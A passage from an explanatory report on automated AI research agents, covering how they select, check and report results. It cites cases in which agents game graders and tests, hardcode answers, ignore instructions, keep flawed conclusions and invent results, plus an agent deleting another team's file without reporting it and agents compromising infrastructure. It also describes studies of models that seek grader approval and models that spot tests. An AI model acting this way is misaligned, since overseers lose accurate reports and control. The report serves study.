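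The last test concerned selection. Both systems run several experiments and use a language model to choose which one to take further. Luo and colleagues gave them five candidates whose validation and test scores agreed on the ranking, then swapped the test scores so that the best candidate on validation became the worst on the test. A system that chose properly, on validation scores, would have made the same choices both times. Over 200 trials per condition, neither did:

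| | Chose the best on validation | Chose the worst on validation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, swapped test scores | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, swapped test scores | 31.5% | 49% |

Both systems showed the test scores to the model that made the choice. This is a fault in the scaffold. Hiding the test scores until the end would correct it, but a better language model might not.

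### The best of ten runs

Selection can distort a result. Suppose an existing method scores 70% on average, and scores vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A new method is no better than the existing one, so it also averages 70%, but an agent runs it ten times and reports the best score.

If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gain from picking the best of ten is

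E[best of 10] − average ≈ 1.54σ.

The agent would therefore report about 71.5% on average, even though the method improves nothing. The expected gain is 0.56σ with two runs, 1.16σ with five and about 2.5σ with a hundred.

The comparison is especially misleading if the agent runs the new method ten times but the old one only once. If the two methods are equally good, all eleven runs are equally likely to be the best, so the best run will use the new method with probability 10/11, or about 91%. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave themselves this kind of advantage in InnovationEval by repeating nearly identical training runs.

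If the agent trains a new model with the same method, the model's expected score is still 70%, and it will beat a new run of the old method only half the time.

Retesting the chosen model on new questions, without retraining it, may not remove the whole gain. Suppose half the variance comes from luck in training and half from which test questions happen to suit the model. The chosen model would then average about 70.8% on the retest, because its training run turned out a little better than usual. That could be a good reason to use this model, but it isn't evidence for the method.

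### Reward hacking

In one AutoResearchEval task, the agent had to learn from example data how to solve differential equations. The instructions file happened to state the exact solution to one of them, sin(π*x*). The agent checked the mathematics carefully and submitted that formula, and its error was close to zero. But it never opened the training data, so it had not done the task.

In another task, the agent had to search through possible designs for correcting errors in a quantum computer. Its program contained a real search, but the search was turned off by default, so when the grader ran the program, it returned a stored answer. The agent had described this in the code's documentation, and the answer may well have come from an earlier search. This example is less clearly dishonest than the first, but the program still did not do what the task required.

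At Amazon, the agent sorting books into clusters was told to raise a measure of how similar the books in each cluster were. It did so by making more and smaller clusters, until many held a single book and the hierarchy was useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues added limits and a measure of usability, but no run met all three of their targets. Much of the problem came from the original measure, since the agent did what it was told, but a person who cared about the purpose would have objected.

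### Lost instructions and memory

The same Amazon agent repeated a failed experiment. Training for 100 epochs, or complete passes through the data, made the model fit its training data too closely. The instructions file included this result and a rule against training for 100 epochs again. The agent tried it at least six times over several runs, each time arguing that circumstances had changed. In the other system, an agent put a forbidden file operation back into its code six times in four iterations.

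Chandran and colleagues blame limited context, the lack of a lasting record of failures, and the agent's readiness to rationalise. In the first case, though, there was a written record. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, suggest why a record may not be enough. In their automated research system, one agent would write down the right lesson, but the agent planning the next experiment would either never receive it or receive it and plan the same thing anyway. They argue that a lesson has to change a specific later step, for example by adding a check that a new plan must pass. Their evidence comes from their own system's records and doesn't include a controlled comparison.

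### Conclusions the data do not support

One AutoResearchEval agent tested whether a simple model could predict a building's heating and cooling needs as well as a neural network. It reported in its abstract that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The arithmetic was correct, but the comparison didn't show whether the simple model was any good, because the neural network had learned almost nothing. The network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, though the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical.

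The agent noted this problem in its own review section, where it wrote that the "headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simpler comparison in a line or two of code, but it left the abstract unchanged.

In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a serious flaw during its review and then reported the conclusion unchanged, which was the most common pattern in the collection. The referee subagents in the shadow evaluations had similarly little effect.

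Fei and colleagues conclude that current models lack the habit of checking their work and acting on what they find, and that this is due to the models rather than the scaffolds. Their design can't rule out the scaffolds as a cause, because no model was tested in more than one. Six of the eight models ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in their own scaffold. They also point out that a scaffold could refuse to accept a report until the agent had dealt with the flaws it found. They did not try this, so it is unclear how much of the problem would remain.

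### Why training can produce these errors

Some of these errors are to be expected from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which strengthens whatever behaviour passes the check. If the check only tests whether a program's output has the right form, an invented number gets the same reward as a real one, and an honest report of failure gets none. Chen, Xiong and colleagues suspected that Claude Code had learned in this way to value work that looks complete. Forgetfulness and misplaced numbers do not need this explanation, because an agent can make those mistakes while trying to do the job properly.

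A model trained with a grader, the automated process that scores its work, might learn to do either what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader.

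They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader liked a certain behaviour and that the company's leaders disliked it. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the copies show the behaviour:

gap = rate(grader likes it, leaders don't) − rate(leaders like it, grader doesn't).

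A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Comparing the two copies matters because a model that reads only about the grader might assume that its users want the same thing as the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, saved during a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. The percentages show how often it broke the promise:

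| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More training made the model's honesty depend much more on the grader's apparent preferences. Later snapshots of the model also matched those preferences more in tests with harmless choices, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap was 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests.

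This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can train a model to seek its grader's approval. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, which have had safety training. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, and they warn that it may be hard to train away. A model that seeks the grader's approval will also behave well in safety training if it can identify what the grader rewards there.

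### How often current models cheat

Current models vary widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan measures cheating by agents on ordinary computing tasks, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

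Gray Swan counts how often models tamper with the scorer, reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross boundaries. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The scenarios are not research tasks, so a model's rate on them doesn't measure how often it would cheat in a research project.

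The low rates at the top show that training capable models doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic may have largely trained the behaviour out, but some models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave accordingly. When Højmark and colleagues told GPT-5.5 in its instructions that the grader and the user wanted different things, it treated this as a test and sided with the user. Gray Swan's results don't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be partly true.

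Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. That seems reasonable, but it is less safe to assume that a model that is honest on one kind of task will be honest on others. Højmark and colleagues found reason to think the tendency to cheat depends on the situation. A model might be honest in conversation and still look for the grader on a coding task that resembles its training.

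### Why the shadow evaluations found so little cheating

In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking and no invented experiments. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Højmark and colleagues note that this model had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model using the same scaffold.

The most obvious difference is that METR's tasks have automatic scores an agent can try to game, while in the shadow evaluations the agent wrote a paper for expert readers and had no score to raise. The main agent's checks on its subagents also kept false reports out of the papers. The lack of a score can't be the whole explanation, though, because most AutoResearchEval tasks had no score either, and agents there still replaced the measure a task called for with an easier one or ran tests that their ideas could not fail.

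The disagreement is partly about how to classify errors. Kirgis and colleagues treated one agent's generalisation from a few failed signals in the shadow evaluations as poor scientific judgement. Fei and colleagues would probably have recorded it as a conclusion that the method did not support, and they might have classed some of the agents' weak experiments as failures of scientific integrity.

The shadow evaluations were also too few to rule out occasional cheating. Claude Opus 4.8, which did most of the work in them, invented results in 3 of its 100 AutoResearchEval runs. If each of the five shadow runs had the same 3% chance of containing invented results, there would be about an 86% chance that none did.

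## How are errors caught, and can the checking be automated?

An invented number does little harm if someone catches it before anyone relies on it. Teams look for errors with everything from proof checkers to a colleague's opinion, and wrong work passes some of these checks much more easily than others. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of the field, ranks checks by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true, and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. It ranks formal proof highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest.

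| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A statement and its proof in a formal language | Valid or invalid | A statement that doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Tests | A program | Pass or fail on chosen inputs | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Held-out evaluation | A model and data it has not seen | A score | A poor measure, or luck after many tries |
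| Independent rerun | Code, data and settings | The same numbers or different ones | Bugs, which run again too |
| Audit of artefacts | A report with its code, logs and data | Claims that lack support | Badly designed experiments, and anything nobody logged |
| AI review of the paper | The paper | Scores and comments | Whatever the paper leaves out |
| Human review | The paper, sometimes with artefacts | A judgement | Whatever the reviewer can't see or has no time to examine |

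People fall back on human review when no other check applies. Ding and colleagues rank expert judgement above an AI model's.

### Formal proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Someone writes a statement and every step of its proof in Lean's language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by the rules of logic, however persuasive the wording. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement is true unless the kernel has a bug.

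Mathematics has become the clearest success of automated research. In November 2026, AI produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the proof to Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

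As with other automatic scores, nobody has to read the failed attempts, and researchers can use the kernel's result as a training reward. Ding and colleagues describe systems that also invent increasingly difficult conjectures and learn from the ones they prove.

Empirical AI research has no equivalent. Logic alone can't settle whether a length penalty shortens a model's reasoning without hurting its accuracy, because the answer depends on how trained models behave. Each attempt to find out takes GPU time and gives a noisy measurement. Mathematics also has a stock of precise questions that people have already judged worth answering, whereas an AI researcher usually has to find the question first.

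Formal proof can still go wrong in the translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives zero when the true answer would be negative, so 3 − 5 = 0. A statement that overlooks this may be provable in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. The risk is small for a famous conjecture, because the statement is short and many experts can read it, even if the proof is long. The risk is larger when a model translates thousands of informal claims and nobody reads the translations.

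### Tests and held-out data

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the right answer. Ding and colleagues point out that passing a test shows that the code does what the test requires, but researchers need to know whether the code supports a scientific claim.

Tests also depend on the program having run, but agents sometimes skip a tool and make up a plausible output for it. Checking the format of the agent's request won't reveal this, because a well-formed request may never have been sent. Ding and colleagues cite a method that looks for signs of skipped tools in the model's internal activity. It is right about 85% of the time, so its results are a useful warning but not conclusive.

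Held-out evaluation tests a method on data that was not used to develop it. It catches methods that fit the quirks of their training data, but it becomes less reliable each time someone uses the score to choose what to try next, as the agents that trained a strong model with a weak supervisor could. A benchmark that the agents don't know about is a much better check, and the experiments on ten alignment failures used one.

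A good held-out score shows that a method works on that data, but not that it works for the reason given in the paper. Ding and colleagues make the same point about programs that search for physical laws, where several equations may fit the same measurements but at most one is the law.

### Running the experiment again

Rerunning the same code with the same random seeds shows whether the reported numbers came from that code, and rerunning it with new seeds shows whether the result depended on a lucky seed. Neither check will expose a bug that distorts every run in the same way. Somebody has to find that kind of bug by reading the code closely or by writing the program again from the paper's description.

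Many published systems can't be rerun exactly from the material released with them. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. These figures cover published systems, not what AI companies keep internally. Nine of the 24 ran the whole research loop by themselves, and only one of those had outside confirmation of its results, from physical experiments. That was CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020 that predates language-model agents.

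Reruns of large experiments are also expensive. Repeating a five-minute experiment ten times takes less than an hour of GPU time, but repeating the final training run of a large model would cost as much as the original run. A company will therefore usually rely on smaller experiments and hope that their results hold at full scale.

### Reading the logs as well as the paper

An audit compares a report with its artefacts, which are the code, logs and data behind it. Luo and colleagues measured how much the artefacts help in detecting the four pitfalls they studied, which include data leakage and choosing results by their test scores. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 automated research projects, half of which contained it. Where a pitfall was rare or absent in the systems' own work, they planted it, for example by changing the code so that the training data included the test data. They then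 used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each project as containing the pitfall or not.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47% | 78% |
| Unflawed projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the model did about as well as a coin toss. The artefacts helped most with data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%, because the code shows directly which data went into training.

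Half the projects in this test were flawed. If the pitfall were rarer, most alarms would be false. With one flawed project in ten, the share of flagged projects that really contained the pitfall would be

(0.1 × 0.78) / (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9 × 0.30) ≈ 0.22,

so somebody would have to investigate four or five alarms to find one real case. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small model even in 2025, and today's best models would probably do better with the same logs. With the paper alone, a better model may not help much, because a paper that omits six failed runs contains no trace of them.

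Locating an error is harder than noticing that something went wrong. Ding and colleagues cite work in which leading models identified the step that caused a failure in a multi-agent system only about 14% of the time. An agent needs to identify that step to know which part of the work to redo.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) studied papers without planted flaws. It introduced ResearchArena, a light scaffold in which an agent is given a field of computer science, chooses an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Three agents each wrote three papers in each of 13 fields, for a total of 117, at a cost of about $9 per paper. An automated reviewer from Stanford scored the papers from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code and logs, and Zhang and colleagues audited the papers by hand.

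| | Score, manuscript only | Score with artefacts | Papers that contradicted their artefacts | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Judging only the manuscripts, the reviewer gave Claude Code's papers about the same score as the average human submission to the 2025 ICLR conference, which received 5.42. Based on the full evidence, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

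The fall in scores can't all be attributed to the artefacts, because the second round also used different reviewers with different instructions. A comparison between fields is less affected by these changes. Kimi Code's papers in fields that need GPUs scored 0.2 points higher than its other papers when reviewers saw only the manuscript, but 0.5 points lower when they could also see the artefacts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that polished papers are easier for agents to write in fields such as computer vision, but the experiments are harder to run correctly.

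Codex's papers were honest partly because it attempted less. Many were pilot studies, and Zhang and colleagues rated 41% as underpowered, meaning the experiments were too small to support much of a conclusion. Most of these papers would pass an audit for honesty, but a research team would learn little from them.

### Checks built into the scaffold

A scaffold can automatically check for evidence and block any claim that lacks it. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) tested this on eight machine-learning tasks that took two to eight minutes each. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old. In the first condition, its instructions told it to reflect on and criticise its own work, but nothing enforced this. It claimed success on all eight tasks, and Chen could verify none of the claims.

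In EviBound, a task counts as verified only if it has a record in MLflow, a program that logs experiments. The record must exist under the ID the agent gave, show that the run finished, and include the promised files. Before any code runs, an approval gate rejects any plan that doesn't name the expected files and measurements, or that has a placeholder where the run's ID should be. After the run, a verification gate looks up the record in MLflow.

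With the verification gate alone, two of the eight tasks failed. In one, the agent logged only five of the eight measurements it had promised. In the other, it gave a placeholder for the run's number and never saved its output. Chen counts these as a 25% rate of false claims, but the gate blocked both, so the approval gate's main benefit was catching the problems before the agent wasted a run. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate rejected the eighth for a placeholder. The whole set took 26 minutes, compared with 24 without gates.

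The first result may be less bad than it sounds, because logging was optional in the version without gates and the agent could have completed a task without leaving a record. Chen also ran each task only once, on the grounds that a record either exists or doesn't, but an agent may log its work on one attempt and forget on the next. The experiment does show that telling an agent to criticise itself is a poor substitute for requiring evidence, but not that the evidence was sound, since an agent could log an invented number or an unfair comparison and still pass both gates.

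*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, an automated research system that checks the numbers in its own papers. Before SAGE writes a paper, it lists the measured values that the paper may report. Afterwards, a program compares every number in the results tables with the measurements, allowing a 1% difference for rounding, and puts dashes in place of any number it can't trace. On one of 12 topics, SAGE had no measured results, so it wrote no paper. The same system without its new method for recovering from failures wrote a paper on that topic with unsupported claims.

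The program reads only the tables, so it can't correct the text. One SAGE paper named the wrong dataset in its text, and another gave a standard deviation in the text that the program had blanked in the table beside it. The program also had a bug in how it read commas, which turned 13,365,000 into "13,---,000" and damaged 24 correct values this way in a single paper before Ma and colleagues fixed the bug.

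A program that only looks for a matching value could also pass a real number that is in the wrong row. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' control test showed how easily even wrong numbers can be matched. To catch misattribution, a check must also verify which experiment and measure each number belongs to.

### AI review of the paper

An AI reviewer can read a paper in minutes at almost no cost, and some automated research systems use one to decide which of their own papers to keep. Zhang and colleagues tested the Stanford AI reviewer on 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. It scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher on average than the rejected ones. The human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points, partly because the conference used those scores to decide which papers to accept. Based on the text of its reviews, the AI reviewer would have accepted 76% of the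 accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

In several audits collected by Ding and colleagues, AI reviewers tended to praise papers too much and to miss serious flaws that human referees caught. They also favoured papers written by AI, marked papers down for critical statements and for disclosing risks, and rewarded confident overclaiming. An agent could therefore improve its score by deleting an honest caveat. In ResearchArena, however, the AI reviewers gave papers more credit for being honest about negative results than human reviewers would have.

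Ding and colleagues also discuss language models that judge other kinds of text. Strong models agree with people's preferences about 80% of the time, but the order and length of the answers affect their verdicts. They also tend to prefer their own writing, probably because they give higher marks to text that is predictable to them, as their own is. A judge can therefore give the same verdict every time and still be wrong.

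Adding more reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 30% of serious flaws. If three reviewers erred independently, all three would miss a flaw only 0.3³ ≈ 3% of the time. But suppose that all three run on one model, which never notices a fifth of the flaws and misses one in eight of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 30%, but the chance that all three miss a flaw is

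0.2 + 0.8 × (1/8)³ ≈ 0.20.

A panel of different models reduces this problem, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may miss some of the same errors. Debate between copies of one model has the same weakness, and the copies may become more confident in a shared mistake.

Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer. Luo and colleagues cite a report that human researchers hid messages in their papers to get better AI reviews, and white text on a white page is enough. An automated system could learn such tricks without anyone intending it. If it is trained to score well with a particular reviewer, it will pick up whatever phrasing raises the score, whether or not the research improves.

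### Human review

People can notice that a comparison is unfair or a question pointless, but only if they see the right material. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its programs' output. The agent never fully completed a task, because the same bad output could come from many different bugs. It made progress again when the feedback drew on the code. A manager who reads only an agent's summary is in a similar position, and a record of the manager's approval doesn't show that anyone looked further.

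Experts also disagree with one another, so it is hard to say what an automated judge should aim for. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a test of judgement about AI safety research built around this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion. Afterwards, it was 68% among preferences that the researchers felt strongly about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

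Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other, and asked models to pick the one the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

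The human figure is also approximate. For many pairs of proposals, no second researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair and compared the two scores. On the 50 pairs where one person had scored both, agreement was 83%. All these figures come from pairs chosen for being clear-cut, and people would agree less often on an ordinary set of proposals.

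One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, their low scores could easily be bad luck, but they give no sign that progress on other agent tasks has carried over to this kind of judgement.

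TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals are good. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones produce useful results, and a model with excellent but unusual judgement would score badly.

### What checking costs

A check has to save more work than it takes. Suppose a task takes a researcher 8 hours. Delegating it to an agent takes half an hour of instruction and 2 hours of checking, and the researcher redoes any unsound result by hand. If a share *p* of the agent's results is sound, the expected human time is

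0.5 + 2 + (1 − *p*) × 8 hours.

When 60% of results are sound, delegation takes 5.7 hours and saves more than a quarter of the researcher's time. At 30%, it takes 8.1 hours, slightly more than doing the task by hand. Delegation breaks even when *p*, the share of sound results, is 2.5/8, or about 31%.

Faster checking lowers that threshold a lot. If an automatic test cuts the checking to 15 minutes, delegation saves time once 9% of results are sound. Undetected errors raise the threshold. If 60% of results are sound and the 2-hour check catches only three in four of the unsound ones, one task in ten ends with a faulty result that everyone believes. The researcher redoes fewer tasks and so seems to save time, but the last row of this table assumes that each undetected error eventually wastes 40 hours because other experiments build on it.

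| Expected human hours per task | 60% of results sound | 30% of results sound |
|---|---|---|
| 2-hour check that catches every error | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 15-minute check that catches every error | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 2-hour check that catches three errors in four | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| The same, with 40 hours lost for each missed error | 8.9 | 13.7 |

With the weaker check and 60% sound results, delegation stops saving time once a missed error wastes more than 31 hours. A team would struggle to notice this, because its timesheets would show 4.9 hours per task until the errors surfaced. The calculation assumes that the researcher's own work is always sound, which makes delegation look somewhat worse than it is.

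A cheap and accurate check also makes it worthwhile to let the agent try again. If 30% of attempts are sound, attempts are independent and each check takes 15 minutes, the agent needs between three and four attempts on average, and the researcher spends about 1.3 hours in all. A leaky check makes retrying dangerous, however. If it passes a quarter of the unsound results and the agent keeps trying until something passes, then

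(0.7 × 0.25) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 37%

of the accepted results will be unsound. The agent doesn't have to be trying to cheat for this to happen.

### Is checking easier than doing the research?

Someone who could never prove the Riemann hypothesis could still use Lean to check a formal proof of it. Optimists about automated research expect AI reviewers to do something similar in other fields, finding faults in work that neither they nor their users could have produced. Some evidence supports this. The AI referee in the shadow evaluations anticipated many of the human graders' objections, and most of the agents that Fei and colleagues studied found serious flaws in their own work, though they did not change their conclusions. Models can often identify errors before they can fix them, so a scaffold that made them act on their own criticism might remove many errors even if the models themselves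 did not improve.

For other parts of research, checking work is harder than producing it. A model can write a plausible research proposal in a few minutes, but a team may need months to find out whether the idea was any good. To learn whether an agent was right to drop a method after one small experiment, somebody also has to run the larger experiment that the agent skipped, because the logs don't contain the data needed to tell.

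Both situations can occur in a single paper. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend asking which check supports each claim, because readers who trust a well-checked claim tend to trust the weaker ones beside it too. In the length-penalty project, a test can confirm that the penalty applies only to correct answers. Held-out problems and new seeds can show whether accuracy really fell, and a program can trace every number in the table to its run. Automating these checks would give the researchers more time to consider whether users can still follow the shorter explanations, and whether anyone will need them once the next model is cheap to run.

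## How much has AI sped up research inside the leading companies?

Faster agents speed up a project by less than their own speed suggests. By Amdahl's law, if they do 60% of the work ten times as fast, the project as a whole goes

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) ≈ 2.2

times as fast, because people still do the rest at their old pace.

Even a company whose projects all finish 2.2 times as fast may not improve its models 2.2 times as fast. It may lack the computing power for the extra experiments, and new improvements may be getting harder to find.

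### Can research labour replace computing power?

Agents add research labour, but most ideas need GPU time to test. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to describe how well one input can replace another. Suppose labour *L* and computing power *C* both start at 1 and matter equally. With *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, research output is

(½*L*^*r* + ½*C*^*r*)^(1/*r*).

As *σ* approaches 1, this becomes √(*L* × *C*), the simple model that Cotra uses. The table shows how much output grows if agents multiply a company's research labour but it gets no more GPUs.

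| *σ* | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

The row for 0.5 is Amdahl's law again, for a project in which half the work gets faster.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ*, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power, for AI companies and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of GPUs. Their other model accounts for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the newest AI models. It gives a *σ* close to zero, which means extra labour achieves almost nothing without more computing power. Both estimates rely on limited data about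 companies' research computing and wages.

The disagreement is largely about whether small experiments are good enough. The agents that improved the AIDE scaffold relied on small trials, and their improvements carried over to new benchmarks. But the label-correcting method that did so well on a small model added only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic had to run the larger test to find that out.

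### When discoveries get harder

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the other obstacle, diminishing returns. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance. The efficiency of training a model to GPT-2's level rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

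In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research effort. AI research has an extra feedback loop, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which can help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. To see whether progress can speed up by itself, they add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones to the effect that runs through AI:

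total = direct effect + (efficiency's effect on capability × capability's effect on research).

If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even if the company adds no people or computers. If it is below 1, progress slows unless the company keeps adding them. Suppose, using invented values, that the direct effect is 0.4, efficiency's effect on capability is 0.8 and capability's effect on research is 0.5. The total is then 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and progress would slow without more people or computers. If capability's effect on research doubled to 1, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate.

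Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number that can be compared over time. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents came out. Over ten points, 9% gains would multiply productivity by about 2.4, and 15% gains by about 4.

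The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could be far off. Cunningham and colleagues also think it has been rising. Still, the calculation separates AI's effect on the rate of progress from its role in the acceleration, which people often confuse. AI could already have doubled a company's rate of progress while the acceleration still depended on hiring more people and buying more GPUs.

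### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached it. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

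Most of the figures in the September report describe how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model calls a day at public prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the top bills at $23,000 a day by November.

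None of this measures research output. An agent that spends the night repeating a failed job adds as much to the running time and the bill as a useful one does. The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring output. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot over that period.

Some smaller signs are more persuasive because nobody was trying to produce them. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Agents seem to have taken over much of the troubleshooting.

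OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes. A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention:

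| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete alone 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Their success rate also fell less with task length than it would if the chance of failure per unit of time were constant. Under that assumption, known as the half-life model, a 46% success rate on one group of tasks implies about 21% on tasks twice as long, but the agents achieved 35%.

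Researchers choose what to delegate, though, so these results don't come from a fixed set of tasks. The table understates the improvement if researchers hand over harder work as agents get better, and overstates it if they have only learned which jobs agents are good at.

The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Much of that code is easy to test for speed and correct output, so a lack of automatic checks can't fully explain the low figure. The code may be hard to write because it has to work with many other parts of a large system.

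In the six months before the September report, people also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, high-level planning made up a tiny share.

OpenAI also lost some research time because of agents, and counts of successful tasks don't include such losses. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training containers. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, Astra-class experiments used 59% less GPU time. Other models took up about 85% of the freed time, though researchers presumably spent some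 of it on second-choice experiments.

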